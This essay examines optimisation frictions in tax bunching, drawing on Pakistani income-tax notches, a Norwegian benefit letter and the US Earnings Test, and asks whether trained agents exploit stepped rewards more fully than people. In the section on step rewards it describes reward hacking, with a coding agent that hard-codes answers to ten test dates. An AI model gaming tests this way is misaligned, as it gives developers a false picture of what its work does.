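# Optimisation frictions: does human bunching at tax thresholds predict how trained agents respond to stepped rewards?

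## Stepped incentives and the argument from human frictions

From 2006 to 2009, Pakistan taxed a self-employed person's whole income at a single rate, which depended on the bracket the income fell in. A trader who declared 500,000 rupees owed 10 per cent, or 50,000 rupees. Declaring one rupee more raised his rate to 12.5 per cent and his bill by 12,500 rupees. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* gives that jump as an example of how strong these incentives were, and the two rates follow from its figures. A trader who declared 510,000 rupees owed 63,750 and kept 446,250. If he had earned 10,000 rupees less, he would have kept 450,000 and had more free time, yet many people in his position did not reduce their income.

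Economists attribute this largely to optimisation frictions, meaning anything other than a person's preferences that keeps them from their best available choice. They may not have noticed the threshold, may have misunderstood it, or may find changing their income too much trouble. Similar thresholds occur in the training of artificial agents, where a developer may give a reward only when the agent's work reaches a certain mark. Such an agent does not have to read a tax form or renegotiate its working hours, so it is natural to expect it to take the gains that people miss. Whether the human evidence supports that expectation depends on exactly what the tax studies measured and on how a jump in the reward affects training.

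### Notches, kinks and bunching

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, distinguishes two ways a tax schedule can change a person's options at a threshold. At a notch, the total payment jumps. At a kink, only the rate on the next unit of income changes, so the total rises smoothly. The table applies the same two rates to both designs. Under the notch, the 12.5 per cent rate applies to all income once it passes 500,000 rupees, while under the kink it applies only to the part above 500,000.

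| Income (rupees) | Tax with a notch | Kept with a notch | Tax with a kink | Kept with a kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490,000 | 49,000 | 441,000 | 49,000 | 441,000 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| 500,001 | 62,500 | 437,501 | 50,000 | 450,001 |
| 510,000 | 63,750 | 446,250 | 51,250 | 458,750 |
| 514,286 | 64,286 | 450,000 | 51,786 | 462,500 |
| 520,000 | 65,000 | 455,000 | 52,500 | 467,500 |

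With the notch, take-home income drops at the first rupee over the threshold and does not recover until earnings reach 514,286 rupees. Anyone in between, in what economists call the dominated region, could have more money and more leisure by earning less. The kink has no such region, because each extra rupee still leaves the earner 87.5 paisa better off. Pakistan now uses kinks for people who live mainly on a salary. PwC's *Taxes on personal income* (2025) gives the tax on 1.2 million rupees as 6,000 rupees and the rate on anything above that as 11 per cent, so one rupee past the threshold adds 11 paisa to the bill.

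Both designs can produce bunching, where more people are on the favourable side of a threshold than would be expected without it. At a kink, some people who would have earned slightly more at the old rate stop at the threshold because the last few rupees are no longer worth the work. How many do so depends on the elasticity, the percentage change in income for a one per cent change in the share of an extra unit of income that the earner keeps. People with zero elasticity do not bunch at a kink, but even they should bunch at a notch, as in Waseem's model, because those in the dominated region lose nothing by moving down to the threshold.

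Waseem lists earlier work on notches outside Pakistan, in American Medicaid, British in-work benefits and car taxes. Most of the bunching literature, however, began with kinks. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* credits Saez (2010) with using bunching at an income-tax kink to estimate the elasticity of taxable income. Kinks are difficult to use for studying frictions because a small amount of bunching has two possible explanations. People may care little about the change in the rate, or they may care a good deal but be unable to act on it.

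Frictions can keep some people from responding to a threshold at all and cause others to land some way from it instead of right beside it. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, model both patterns together. In their model, bunching spreads out around kinks, and the dominated region above a notch thins out without emptying. At the Pakistani income thresholds, Waseem found that many people did not respond and that those who did rarely missed, mostly landing just under the line. Chetty, in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, measures the size of a friction by the loss of well-being that people will tolerate before they adjust.

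### Reinforcement learning and step rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through many rounds of trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards as it brings a mug closer to the sink and a negative reward if it breaks the mug. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

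1. The agent meets a situation and draws an action at random, according to the probabilities in its policy.
2. The environment, or a scoring program, returns a number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which brought a higher reward become more likely in that situation, and actions which brought a lower one become less likely.

Some algorithms change the probabilities directly. Others first estimate how much reward each action tends to bring and then favour the actions with the best estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats both as ways of solving the same kind of optimisation problem, that of finding the policy with the highest expected reward over time. The randomness in the first step of the loop makes the agent explore, which means trying varied actions. Without exploration, the agent never comes across the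 better ones.

Developers now use the same loop to train language models. They first train a model on very large amounts of text and then, as Dharna and colleagues describe, use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills such as mathematics and coding. The action is a piece of text, for example a computer program, and the reward comes from a check on that text.

A step reward is a training reward that jumps when an outcome reaches a threshold. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to write a function that converts dates from one format to another, then run ten tests on it. The reward is 1 if the function passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise, so a function that passes nine gets the same reward as one that passes none. Giving a tenth of a point for each test passed would replace the one large jump with ten small ones.

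This step runs in the opposite direction from the trader's, because the agent does better by crossing a line and the trader does better by stopping below one. The closer tax analogy is a threshold at which the bill falls. Kleven and Waseem (2012) point out in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* that the people who bunch at such a threshold come from below. The reversal changes what it means to leave a gain untaken, because the trader can reach the good side by working less, while a person below a favourable threshold has to work more and may reasonably decide that the gain is not worth the effort. An agent in training has no such reason by default, since effort does not reduce its reward unless the developer subtracts a penalty for it.

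A taxpayer "exploits" a notch, in the sense used here, if he ends up on the lower-tax side because the notch is there. This need not involve cheating. He may work less or he may under-report, and Waseem's estimates of taxable income include both. Similarly, the coding agent can write a function that really converts dates, or one that recognises the ten test dates and prints the expected answers. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Both programs earn a reward of 1, so an update based only on the reward does not distinguish between them.

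### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the inference from taxpayers to agents goes as follows.

1. Many people leave available gains at notches untaken.
2. Frictions, not preferences, explain this.
3. Trained agents lack those frictions.
4. No barriers of similar size take their place.

Conclusion: trained agents will exploit step rewards more completely than the human evidence suggests.

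Premise 1 comes from tax records. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013), the published version of the Pakistani study, reports that most taxpayers in dominated regions did not respond to the notch, though the share was about half at the 500,000-rupee threshold.

The dominated region also makes premise 2 plausible. A trader earning 530,000 rupees may prefer the extra money to the extra leisure, and an outside observer cannot call that a mistake. A trader earning 510,000 could have more of both. If he wants both, his preferences cannot explain his position, so something else must. This reasoning does not identify the friction, because inattention, a wrong belief about the tax schedule and adjustment costs would each leave him in the same position.

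Premise 3 is a claim about what agents are like. The frictions in the Pakistani study have human causes, such as contracts that fix wage earners' hours and taxpayers' mistakes about the rate schedule. A trained agent has no such contract, and no one has to notice a threshold for it to affect training, because the algorithm uses every reward in the update whether or not the agent represents the rule that produced it.

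Premise 4 is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An agent could be free of every human friction and still fail at a step for reasons that no taxpayer has. Rawat's survey mentions several possible reasons: the guarantees for reinforcement learning assume sufficient exploration, results are sensitive to settings and starting points, and training can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has done so. Premise 4 allows for these barriers but requires them to be smaller than the human ones, so it needs evidence about their relative size.

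Much of the argument's appeal comes from recorded cases of agents finding loopholes. Dharna and colleagues write that models trained with reinforcement learning are "exceptionally prone" to behaviour that defeats the purpose of the objective, and they present 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour across machine learning. The anecdotes are good evidence that agents do this. But they chose the cases for being surprising and left out runs in which an agent passed a loophole by, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents exploit loopholes. The conclusion above needs that rate because it compares agents with taxpayers.

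### Two cases and three meanings of "more completely"

The phrase "trained agent" covers two different situations. In the first, the agent trains on the step itself. It meets the threshold thousands of times and the pass/fail reward drives its updates, so the threshold partly shapes its final policy. In the second, the agent meets a new step after training is over. A firm might have a language model plan a trader's income under the old Pakistani schedule, or tell it that a report will earn a bonus only if it scores at least 80 points. The outcome doesn't update the model, so the agent responds only if its existing policy, given a description of the threshold, already makes the profitable action likely.

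Premises 3 and 4 mean different things depending on whether the agent trains on the step or encounters it in use. An agent that trains on the step can hardly be inattentive to the reward, but its exploration may never produce an outcome on the far side. An agent that encounters the step in use could misread the schedule, much as a person could misread a tax form. Evidence about one case does not automatically apply to the other.

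"More completely" is ambiguous as well, and the trader's notch shows how.

It can mean that more of the population responds. Among taxpayers, this means more people leave the dominated region. An agent is not a population in the ordinary sense, but a developer can run the same policy many times, or train many policies, and measure the share of runs that end on the good side of the step.

It can mean that responders come from further away. Waseem estimates that the most responsive traders at the 500,000-rupee threshold came from about 40,000 rupees above it, well outside the dominated region, so they gave up take-home income for leisure. For a coding agent, the corresponding distance is how far below the threshold its work can be at the start of training and still end up reaching it. An agent that starts at two passed tests has much further to go to reach ten than one that starts at nine.

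Or it can mean that the agent captures more of the available gain. The trader on 510,000 rupees could keep 3,750 rupees more by dropping to exactly 500,000. If he overshoots to 497,000, he keeps 447,300, a gain of only 1,050. Waseem found this kind of overshooting in Pakistan, which taxed people more heavily if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Some of those who responded to the rule reduced that share much further than they needed to.

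In a simple pass/fail task, the share of runs that respond equals the share of the gain captured, since each run earns everything or nothing. The two can differ when a reward has several steps, because an agent may clear the lowest step in every run and never try for the next. Distance from the threshold is a separate consideration, even in a pass/fail task. An agent that always raises nine passes to ten, but never two to ten, would respond more fully than Pakistani traders did close to the threshold and perhaps less fully than they did further away.

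## How a notch reveals people who fail to respond

To test premise 1, researchers have to count the people who pass up a gain, and they cannot do this at a kink. Suppose that 100 more taxpayers than expected report an income right at a kink, and that without the kink there would have been 10 people in every 1,000-rupee band above it. The 100 could be everyone from the first 10,000 rupees above the kink, or half of the people from the first 20,000, if the other half would have liked to move but did not notice the threshold or could not change their hours. Counting the people who remain above the kink does not show which is true, because people with higher incomes also work a little less and take the place of those who moved.

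In Danish tax records, Chetty and his co-authors found that larger kinks produced larger estimated elasticities. They attribute this to search costs, since more workers will look for a job with different hours when the tax saving is larger. After fitting a model of these costs to the data, they put the long-run elasticity at 0.34 or more, about ten times what standard methods gave for the same wage earners. That estimate depends on the model being right. A notch allows a more direct measurement of frictions, because it creates a range of incomes that would be empty without them.

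### The width of the dominated region

A person exactly at the cutoff keeps (1 − old rate) × cutoff. A person above it keeps (1 − new rate) × income. The dominated region ends at the income where the two amounts are equal, which makes its width

width = (jump in rate × cutoff) / (1 − new rate)

In Pakistan, the tax rate for the self-employed rose from 5 to 7.5 per cent of all income at 300,000 rupees. A trader who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, but at 304,000 he keeps only 281,200. He has to do enough extra work to earn about 308,108 before he keeps 285,000 again. The range of incomes that leave him with less than he would keep at 300,000 therefore spans (0.025 × 300,000) / 0.925, or about 8,108 rupees.

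Nobody who wants both money and free time should choose an income in the range just above a tax notch, whatever their elasticity. Researchers can therefore use that range to separate frictions from preferences, which they can't do with a kink.

This argument needs two qualifications. First, a person who works more this year may gain experience that raises his pay later, which could justify an income near the top of the region. Waseem shows that this shrinks the region without eliminating it, because just above the cutoff the tax loss is large and the extra experience from earning a few more rupees is negligible. Second, once the tax year is over, a trader who has earned 305,000 can reach the cutoff only by underreporting his income, and he may prefer to report truthfully. Because the model includes only money and leisure, his honesty would count as a friction.

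### From the people who stay to the people who would have moved

The unresponsive share is the number of people in the dominated region divided by the number expected there without the notch. If 100 people would have been there and 70 remain, the share is 0.7.

The same number corrects the size of the pile below the cutoff. If only 30 per cent of people were able to respond, the bunching that researchers observe is 30 per cent of what it would have been without frictions, so they multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. In Waseem's model the relation is

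extra people at the cutoff ≈ people per rupee × (1 − unresponsive share) × average frictionless response

where the last term is the average distance, in rupees, from which people would come down to the cutoff if nothing held them back.

The correction can reverse the conclusion drawn from the data. Suppose the pile just below 300,000 rupees contains 100 extra people, and 70 of the 100 people expected in the dominated region are still there. Only 30 of the bunchers then came from that region. The other 70 came from higher incomes and gave up take-home pay in exchange for leisure, which people with zero elasticity would not do. Someone who looked only at the pile might miss this and infer zero elasticity, because the pile would be the same size if the dominated region had emptied and nobody else had moved. If 30 per cent of people moved at every distance, the bunchers came from the first 27,000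 rupees above the cutoff, and without frictions the pile would have held about 333 extra people.

### The Pakistani returns and the missing comparison

Kleven and Waseem had access to every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan. Their March 2012 working paper covers the tax years 2006 to 2008, with about a million returns a year. Waseem's 2013 thesis, which contains a later version of the study, adds 2009, bringing the total to about 4 million returns. These filers were not typical Pakistanis. The tax began above the 80th percentile of income, more than 99 per cent of filers were men, and about half were self-employed. Waseem suspects that they were also more compliant than the general population, since they had chosen to file.

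The returns show how many people were in the dominated region, but the researchers had to estimate how many would have been there without the notch.

1. They sorted taxpayers into narrow income bands, 500 rupees wide in the later version, and counted the people in each.
2. They set aside a window around the notch in which people's responses to it had distorted the counts.
3. They fitted a smooth curve, a polynomial, to the counts outside the window and extended it across the gap. The curve served as the counterfactual, the distribution expected without the notch.
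4. They compared the actual counts with the curve. People above the curve just below the cutoff were the excess, and the shortfall on the other side was the missing group.

The lower edge of the window was easy to see because the pile was sharp. To find the upper edge, Waseem widened the window in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the number of people missing above the cutoff equalled the number of extra people below it. This assumes that the extra people would have been above the cutoff if there were no notch.

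Round numbers complicated the count. In the working paper, almost 60 per cent of the self-employed reported incomes in even thousands, probably because they kept poor records. Every notch was at a round number, so some of the people there would have reported that figure anyway. Kleven and Waseem first analysed only the people who did not round. They then used round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000, to predict how much rounding to expect at the notches in the full sample. They also allowed for incomes that are round by the month, since 240,000 a year is 20,000 a month. The estimated frictions were nearly the same in both samples. Only about 8 per cent of wage earners rounded, so the problem hardly affected them.

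A 2008 tax reform provided a check on the procedure. The government gave wage earners a second schedule with kinks and let them use whichever schedule cost them less. It also raised the thresholds. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, apart from a small amount at 500,000 rupees, where wage earners below the line could still avoid filing a return. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the bunching, and that incomes there would otherwise have been smoothly distributed. The new kinks produced little bunching, which Kleven and Waseem could not distinguish statistically from zero.

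### How many people stayed

The two versions of the study agree closely on the main result, although the later one has a wider range for the self-employed.

| | Kleven and Waseem, March 2012 | Waseem, July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed who did not respond | 50–80% | 51–86% |
| Wage earners who did not respond | about 90% | up to 90% |
| Frictionless bunching, self-employed | 2–5 times observed | 2–7 times observed |
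| Frictionless bunching, wage earners | 10 times observed | 10 times observed |

The 2013 figures for the self-employed come from the detailed results at the four notches between 300,000 and 600,000 rupees, among people who did not round their reported incomes. The introduction to the same version still has the older ranges. In the published article, Kleven and Waseem describe the frictionless response as extremely large, which is consistent with either set of figures.

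These percentages describe only people in a narrow band of incomes. In 2007, only about 1 per cent of self-employed filers and firms reported an income within 500 rupees above a notch. The 80 per cent figure for Pakistani traders is the share who were still in the dominated region among those whose incomes would have put them there, not the share of all traders who lost money to a notch in a given year.

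Many others did respond. Among the self-employed who did not round, the excess number of people below each of the four notches was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a single 500-rupee band. Notches with more bunching had fewer people stuck above them, and once Waseem corrected for frictions, the amount of bunching was almost the same at each. This suggests that traders at different incomes wanted to respond to about the same degree, but that the share who did so varied.

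For wage earners, the excess was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the number expected in one band, though their notches were also smaller. Kleven and Waseem checked whether wage earners were changing their work or only their tax returns. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which makes wages harder to misreport than other income and deductions. Bunching in wages alone was about two-thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, so they attribute about two-thirds of the response to real changes in earnings.

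A self-employed person just above one of the notches studied lost 2.5 per cent of his gross income, and Waseem infers that most people faced frictions worth at least that much. By comparison, *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* puts the typical cost of ignoring the tax changes in earlier labour-supply studies at under 1 per cent of earnings. But the 2.5 per cent applies only right at the cutoff, so the inference is strongest for people near it. At 304,000 rupees the trader could gain about 1.3 per cent of his income by moving down, and at 308,000 he could gain 100 rupees and some free time.

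In Waseem's estimates, the unresponsive share was almost the same in the lower half of the region as in the whole region, even though people in the lower half had more to gain by moving. This suggests that most people either moved easily or would have needed a much larger gain to move, and that few had frictions just large enough to stop them at 307,000 but not at 301,000. It also counts against the idea that people stayed for the sake of their careers, since that motive is strongest near the top of the region. The reasons they stayed, from mistakes about the rates to fixed working hours, are a separate question.

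### Large responses and small elasticities

To get from bunching to an elasticity, Kleven and Waseem consider the person who comes down to the cutoff from furthest away. He must be indifferent between the cutoff and the best income available to him above it, because anyone slightly higher up stays there. Their model treats a person's well-being as take-home pay minus the cost of the effort needed to earn it. For a notch like Pakistan's, his indifference gives the condition

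1/(1 + r) − [1/(1 + 1/e)] × [1/(1 + r)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] × (1 − s)^(1 + e) = 0

Here e is the elasticity and r is the distance he moves, as a share of the cutoff. The term s is the jump in the tax rate divided by the share of income that people keep below the cutoff. There is no simple formula for e, but a computer can find the value that satisfies the equation.

At the 300,000-rupee notch, the working paper's corrected estimate of the response was 26,700 rupees, or 8.9 per cent of the cutoff. With s equal to 0.025/0.95, the elasticity is about 0.10, so a 1 per cent cut in the share of each extra rupee that people keep would reduce their earnings by only about 0.1 per cent.

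A small elasticity can produce such a large response because the notch creates a very strong incentive. A trader who earns 326,700 rupees instead of 300,000 pays about 9,500 rupees more in tax, which is 36 per cent of the additional earnings. If the same two rates had met at a kink, he would have paid 7.5 per cent of the additional earnings. Inside the dominated region, the effective rate is above 100 per cent.

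At some notches, the people in the dominated region account for almost the whole response. For wage earners at 700,000 rupees, the corrected response was 12,400 rupees and the dominated region was 11,351 rupees wide. A response of that size could occur with hardly anyone giving up money for leisure, and the estimated elasticity was 0.002.

The calculation with the unresponsive share arguably gives a lower bound, because the share comes from the dominated region, where moving is most attractive. A trader at 302,000 rupees gains both money and leisure by dropping to 300,000. One at 320,000 would lose 11,000 rupees of take-home pay, so if he values the extra leisure at only slightly more than that, a minor inconvenience will keep him where he is. More than 70 per cent of such people may be stuck, in which case multiplying by 3.3 corrects too little. The calculation would be exact if each person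 faced either no friction or a prohibitive amount, because the same share would then stay put at every distance from the cutoff. The method also misses people who drop well below the cutoff, which is another reason the true response is larger than the estimate.

For an upper bound, the researchers find the income above the cutoff where the actual distribution meets the fitted curve again. No one beyond that point seems to have moved to the cutoff. The researchers assume that everyone has the same elasticity as the people who moved furthest, so frictions must explain why anyone remains between the cutoff and that point. If some people would respond less to the tax even without frictions, this overstates the typical response. For the cutoff at 300,000 rupees, the working paper put the point 45,000 rupees higher and estimated an elasticity of 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the lower bound.

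The upper bound is much less stable than the lower one. For the 500,000-rupee cutoff, the working paper placed the meeting point 76,200 rupees above the cutoff. The later version, which used another year of returns and a different rule for finding that point, placed it about 40,000 rupees above. Many of the later version's upper-bound elasticities were not statistically significant.

In the later version, the lower bounds on self-employed workers' elasticities are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, and the upper bounds are mostly between 0.10 and 0.25. At the 200,000-rupee notch, however, the lower bound is 0.30 and the upper bound is above 1. Wage earners' elasticities were generally around 0.05 or less. Waseem notes that the estimates would have been extremely close to zero without the correction for frictions.

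### Objections to the estimates

The main objection to bunching methods is about the curve that researchers draw through the gap. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) proves that a kink alone cannot determine the elasticity, even if everyone responds perfectly. The 100 extra people at a kink might have come from a 10,000-rupee range with 10 people per thousand rupees, or from a 5,000-rupee range with 20 per thousand. Nobody can observe how people would have been distributed in that range without the kink, and for any elasticity, some distribution fits the data.

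They show that this matters by re-estimating responses to the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low-income workers. For married self-employed people, the elasticity is 0.77 under the usual assumption that the hidden part of the distribution is a straight line. It falls to 0.55 after allowing for differences in taxpayers' characteristics, and could be as low as 0.48 under a weaker assumption that only limits how steep the distribution can be. Their estimates for unmarried self-employed people hardly depended on the assumption.

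Their analysis is more favourable to notches. If everyone responds perfectly, a notch leaves an empty range of incomes above it, and the width of that range can be used to calculate the elasticity, assuming only that the distribution is smooth. But the Pakistani returns contain no empty range. To estimate the elasticity, Kleven and Waseem have to assume that the share of people who don't respond is the same outside the dominated region as inside it, and Waseem acknowledges that this assumption is considerably stronger than the others. The proof therefore supports using notches to estimate elasticities more than it supports the Pakistani estimates.

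Goff, in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, argues that researchers should report a range of possible responses instead of a single figure. He says the common method of fitting a polynomial across the gap is often internally inconsistent in practice but can be repaired. He instead limits the shape of the hidden distribution and calculates the largest and smallest average response that those limits allow. To test whether the limits are realistic, he extracted data from the graphs in 27 published bunching studies, two-thirds of which included a comparison distribution, for example from a year without the threshold. The limits usually held, but they failed in a substantial minority of the studies, often only slightly. When people miss the threshold or make other errors, Goff's ranges become wider because researchers must extend the distribution over a larger gap.

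The finding that many people stay in dominated regions depends much less on these assumptions. It requires no model of effort or elasticity, only an estimate of how many people would have been in a narrow range directly above the cutoff without the notch. If the true number were 20 per cent higher than the fitted curve implied, the unresponsive share would fall from 86 to 72 per cent at the notch where the self-employed responded least, and from 51 to about 43 per cent at the notch where they responded most. Premise 1 would still hold, because it requires only that many people forgo money and leisure they could have had.

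The scaled-up bunching is more sensitive to error, especially for wage earners. If 70 people remain where the curve predicts 100, the multiplier is 3.3, and a 5 per cent error in the prediction puts it anywhere from 3.0 to 3.8. If 90 remain, the multiplier is 10, but the same error puts it anywhere from 7 to 19. The tenfold figure therefore shows that frictions suppressed most of the wage earners' response, but it is too imprecise to measure how much more a frictionless agent would respond. The elasticities are even less certain because they include this error and also depend on the model of effort and on how frictions vary with distance from the cutoff.

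## Why people do not respond: inattention, misperception and adjustment costs

A trader may stay in a dominated region because he doesn't know about the threshold, has a wrong belief about it or faces adjustment costs. He may also not want to leave, and if many people don't, premise 2 is wrong. To tell these reasons apart, researchers look for cases where only one of them changes, such as when a letter explains the rule to some people and not to others.

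### Who makes dominated choices in Pakistan

Kleven and Waseem used Pakistani tax returns for 2007 and 2008 to study which taxpayers report incomes in the first 500 rupees above a notch. They used the same range at every notch because dominated regions get wider as incomes rise, and counting everyone in them would have made high earners look more prone to mistakes than they were.

People who had filed returns before were much less likely than newcomers to be just above a notch. Taxpayers who had already made a dominated choice were much more likely to make another. People near the top of the income distribution made fewer dominated choices than those near the bottom, and firms made fewer than individuals. People with income from capital or property also made fewer, though this difference was not always statistically significant.

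Fixed working hours do not easily explain the repeated mistakes. Inflation in Pakistan was 10 to 20 per cent a year, and the self-employed thresholds did not rise with it. If a trader reported 300,300 rupees one year, did the same work the next, and his income kept pace with prices, he would have earned over 330,000 rupees, well past the end of the dominated region at 308,108. The pattern was also stronger among the self-employed than among wage earners, who have less control over their hours. Kleven and Waseem conclude that people often misunderstood the schedule or did not know about it, although they accept that the cost of changing hours may have stopped some people from adjusting.

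A simpler habit could produce the same pattern. Someone with poor records might copy last year's figure onto this year's return and so appear above the same notch twice. He would be ignoring the notch, but he might still understand the rule. The result on filing experience has a similar weakness, because first-time filers may run newer businesses or differ in other ways from experienced filers.

The 2008 reform provides a cleaner example, because wage earners could choose between its two schedules without changing their work. For incomes in a range above each threshold, the schedule with kinks always gave a lower tax bill, yet about 20 per cent of wage earners in that range used the other one. Neither fixed hours nor honesty can explain this, since the law allowed everyone to use the cheaper schedule whatever their hours.

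The other 80 per cent chose correctly in the first year of a complicated reform, whereas about 90 per cent of wage earners in dominated regions had failed to respond to the old notches. The comparison is rough, because people probably have the tax schedule in front of them when they fill in a return but not when they agree a salary months earlier. Still, the gap suggests that many wage earners could follow the rules when they only had to do a calculation, and that something else held them back when they had to change their earnings.

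### A letter to Norwegian benefit recipients

Kostøl and Myhre (2021), in *Labor Supply Responses to Learning the Tax and Benefit Schedule*, used a letter from the Norwegian social security agency to test the effect of ignorance more directly. They studied people who received disability benefits and also worked. These recipients could earn up to a limit without losing benefits. In January 2015 the limit fell from about $12,000 a year to $8,000. Until then, about half of recipients had faced a notch at the limit and the other half a kink. After the change, all of them faced a kink, and they lost about 66 cents in benefits for each dollar they earned above the limit.

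In a survey that the agency carried out shortly before the rules changed, most recipients knew that a change was coming, but only 34 per cent of those with earnings knew how it would affect them (Kostøl and Myhre, 2020, discussion paper).

In June 2015 the agency projected each recipient's annual earnings from the first months of the year and wrote to those it expected to exceed the new limit. The letter stated the exact limit and that earning more would always increase their total income. It also directed them to a website where they could calculate their income at any level of earnings. Employers could correct their wage reports later, so some people whose corrected earnings met the criterion never received a letter.

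This left 3,642 people with a letter and 1,521 similar people without one. Kostøl and Myhre gave more weight to the people without a letter who most resembled the recipients in age, benefits, family situation and schooling. The weighted groups' earnings in 2014 did not differ significantly, even though the weights were not based on those earnings. Their earnings were also similar from January to May 2015.

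By August both groups had begun to bunch at the new limit. Over the following months, people who had received the letter bunched there more sharply, while many of those who had not ended the year closer to the old limit. The estimated elasticity was 0.15 with the letter and 0.06 without it. The effect persisted into 2016, and contract data suggest that people negotiated new terms with their employers or worked fewer hours. From July to December, the employment rate of the group that received the letter fell by 17 per cent relative to the other group, perhaps because some people stopped working once they were close to the limit.

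Kostøl and Myhre use the difference in bunching to estimate how far people misjudged the rule. In their model, each person acts as if the benefit reduction above the limit were θ times its true size. Someone who understands the rule has a θ of 1, and someone who has not noticed it has a θ of 0. If the letter corrected everyone's beliefs and changed nothing else, then on average

θ = bunching without the letter / bunching with the letter

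Bunching was 2.5 times the height of the comparison distribution among people who did not get the letter and 4.5 times among those who did, so θ was about 0.56. It was 0.39 when Kostøl and Myhre used one comparison distribution for both groups. We cannot tell from either figure whether everyone underestimated the reduction by about half or about half of the people missed the new limit.

Kostøl and Myhre also estimate how much of the total friction came from a lack of information. Using the 2014 notch and the unresponsive share above it, they calculate that the people eligible for the letter would have had an elasticity of about 0.36 without frictions. The uninformed group's elasticity was 0.06, which is 0.30 lower. The letter closed 0.09 of that gap, or about 31 per cent. In the published version, they put the frictionless elasticity at 0.3 and estimate that lack of information accounts for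 at least 30 per cent of the total friction. They treat this as a minimum because some people will have ignored or misunderstood the letter.

That minimum is uncertain. The share falls to 22 per cent with a separate comparison distribution for each group, and the frictionless elasticity of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.09. The calculation also assumes that people's underlying elasticity was the same in 2014 and 2015. The discussion paper's abstract gives a larger figure of two-thirds, but in the text this refers only to the extra friction that appeared after the rules changed.

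Earlier changes in the Norwegian rules show how long learning can take. The limit went up in 1997 and again in 1998, and the share of people who failed to respond to the notch rose sharply. The share took three or four years to return to its 1996 level of about half. Among new recipients, it fell from 55 per cent in the year they joined the programme to less than 40 per cent five years later.

Only 10 per cent of recipients in the dominated region were still there after the first year, and almost all the others moved to the limit or further below it. Before 2015 the agency often corrected a person's benefits the following year, once it had the tax data, so recipients who had crossed the notch might have learned of it from the correction. Five years later, only 5 per cent had moved to earnings above the region, so it is unlikely that many had accepted a temporary loss to advance their careers.

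Information had weaker effects in two other studies that Kostøl and Myhre cite. Chetty and Saez found that information from tax preparers about the Earned Income Tax Credit had no average effect on earnings. Liebman and Luttmer found that a brochure about American pension rules raised older people's participation in the labour force by 5 per cent. The Norwegian letter may have worked better because it reached people close to the limit a few months after the limit had moved.

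### Mistaking a kink for a notch

People who do not know about a threshold respond too little. A wrong belief about it can make them respond too much, as with the American Social Security Earnings Test, which applies to people who claim a pension before their normal retirement age and keep working. In 2019 a claimant under 66 could earn $17,640 without any reduction and lost one dollar of benefits for every two dollars above that. This is a kink, so someone who earned $100 over the limit lost only $50. The government usually pays a higher pension later to make up for the withheld benefits, so the true loss is even smaller.

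Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, argue that some claimants mistake this kink for a notch. In their model, a claimant with this belief and a pension of $12,000 a year expects to lose half of it, or $6,000, if he earns one dollar over the limit. The researchers do not know how large a loss people actually imagine, but anyone who expects to lose a substantial sum has a strong reason to stay below the limit.

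Gelber and colleagues' main sample consists of 31 million Americans born between 1939 and 1953, whose wages were reported by employers. Nearly all of the bunching was below the limit. If people had understood the kink, they should have bunched on both sides of it, since few workers can choose their annual earnings to the dollar. The researchers simulated several explanations for this asymmetry, assuming each time that half of the people did not respond at all.

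| Assumption in the simulation | Share of bunching below the limit |
|---|---|
| People understand the kink | about one-third |
| People understand the kink, and the number of earners falls steeply as earnings rise | just over half |
| People dislike losing benefits somewhat more than losing other income | no more than one-third |
| People dislike losing benefits much more than losing other income | 59–67% |
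| 30% of people mistake the kink for a notch and 20% understand it | nearly all |

The lopsided bunching also appeared at ages when the distribution of earnings around the limit was almost flat, which is another reason why a steep fall in the number of earners is a poor explanation for it.

A strong dislike of losing benefits was harder to exclude, so Gelber and colleagues looked at who stopped working. A claimant who would otherwise have earned $17,700 in 2019 stood to lose $30 in benefits. Hardly anyone would give up a job over $30, however much they disliked losing benefits. But someone who believed the limit was a notch, and so expected to lose thousands, might stop working if he could not easily work a little less. The share of people in work should therefore drop suddenly at the limit only if some of them hold that belief.

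They found a drop of about 0.3 percentage points, which in their model implies that at least 4.5 per cent of the sample made this mistake. The share is larger than the drop because most people who feared a notch would rather reduce their earnings slightly than leave work. The 4.5 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the drop itself is good evidence of the mistake as long as no other rule takes effect at the same level of earnings.

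The belief is far more common in surveys. Gelber and colleagues cite Lyon and Catlin, who asked 1,131 Americans whether a raise that moved someone into a higher tax bracket could reduce their take-home pay because the higher rate would apply to all of their income. About 74 per cent agreed. Many of them may never have acted on that belief, and the question was about tax brackets, not the Earnings Test. Gelber and colleagues also cite Sullivan, who found that videos explaining tax brackets made the misunderstanding less common.

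Correcting claimants' mistaken belief that the Earnings Test kink is a notch would reduce bunching there. An agent that understood the rule would respond less than these claimants do, so the human response to a kink is not always a lower bound on the response of an agent without frictions. Researchers who assume that everyone understood the kink will also overestimate the elasticity, because even a small elasticity can produce a large response to a notch. At a real notch, the claimants' belief would be correct and would cause no excess response.

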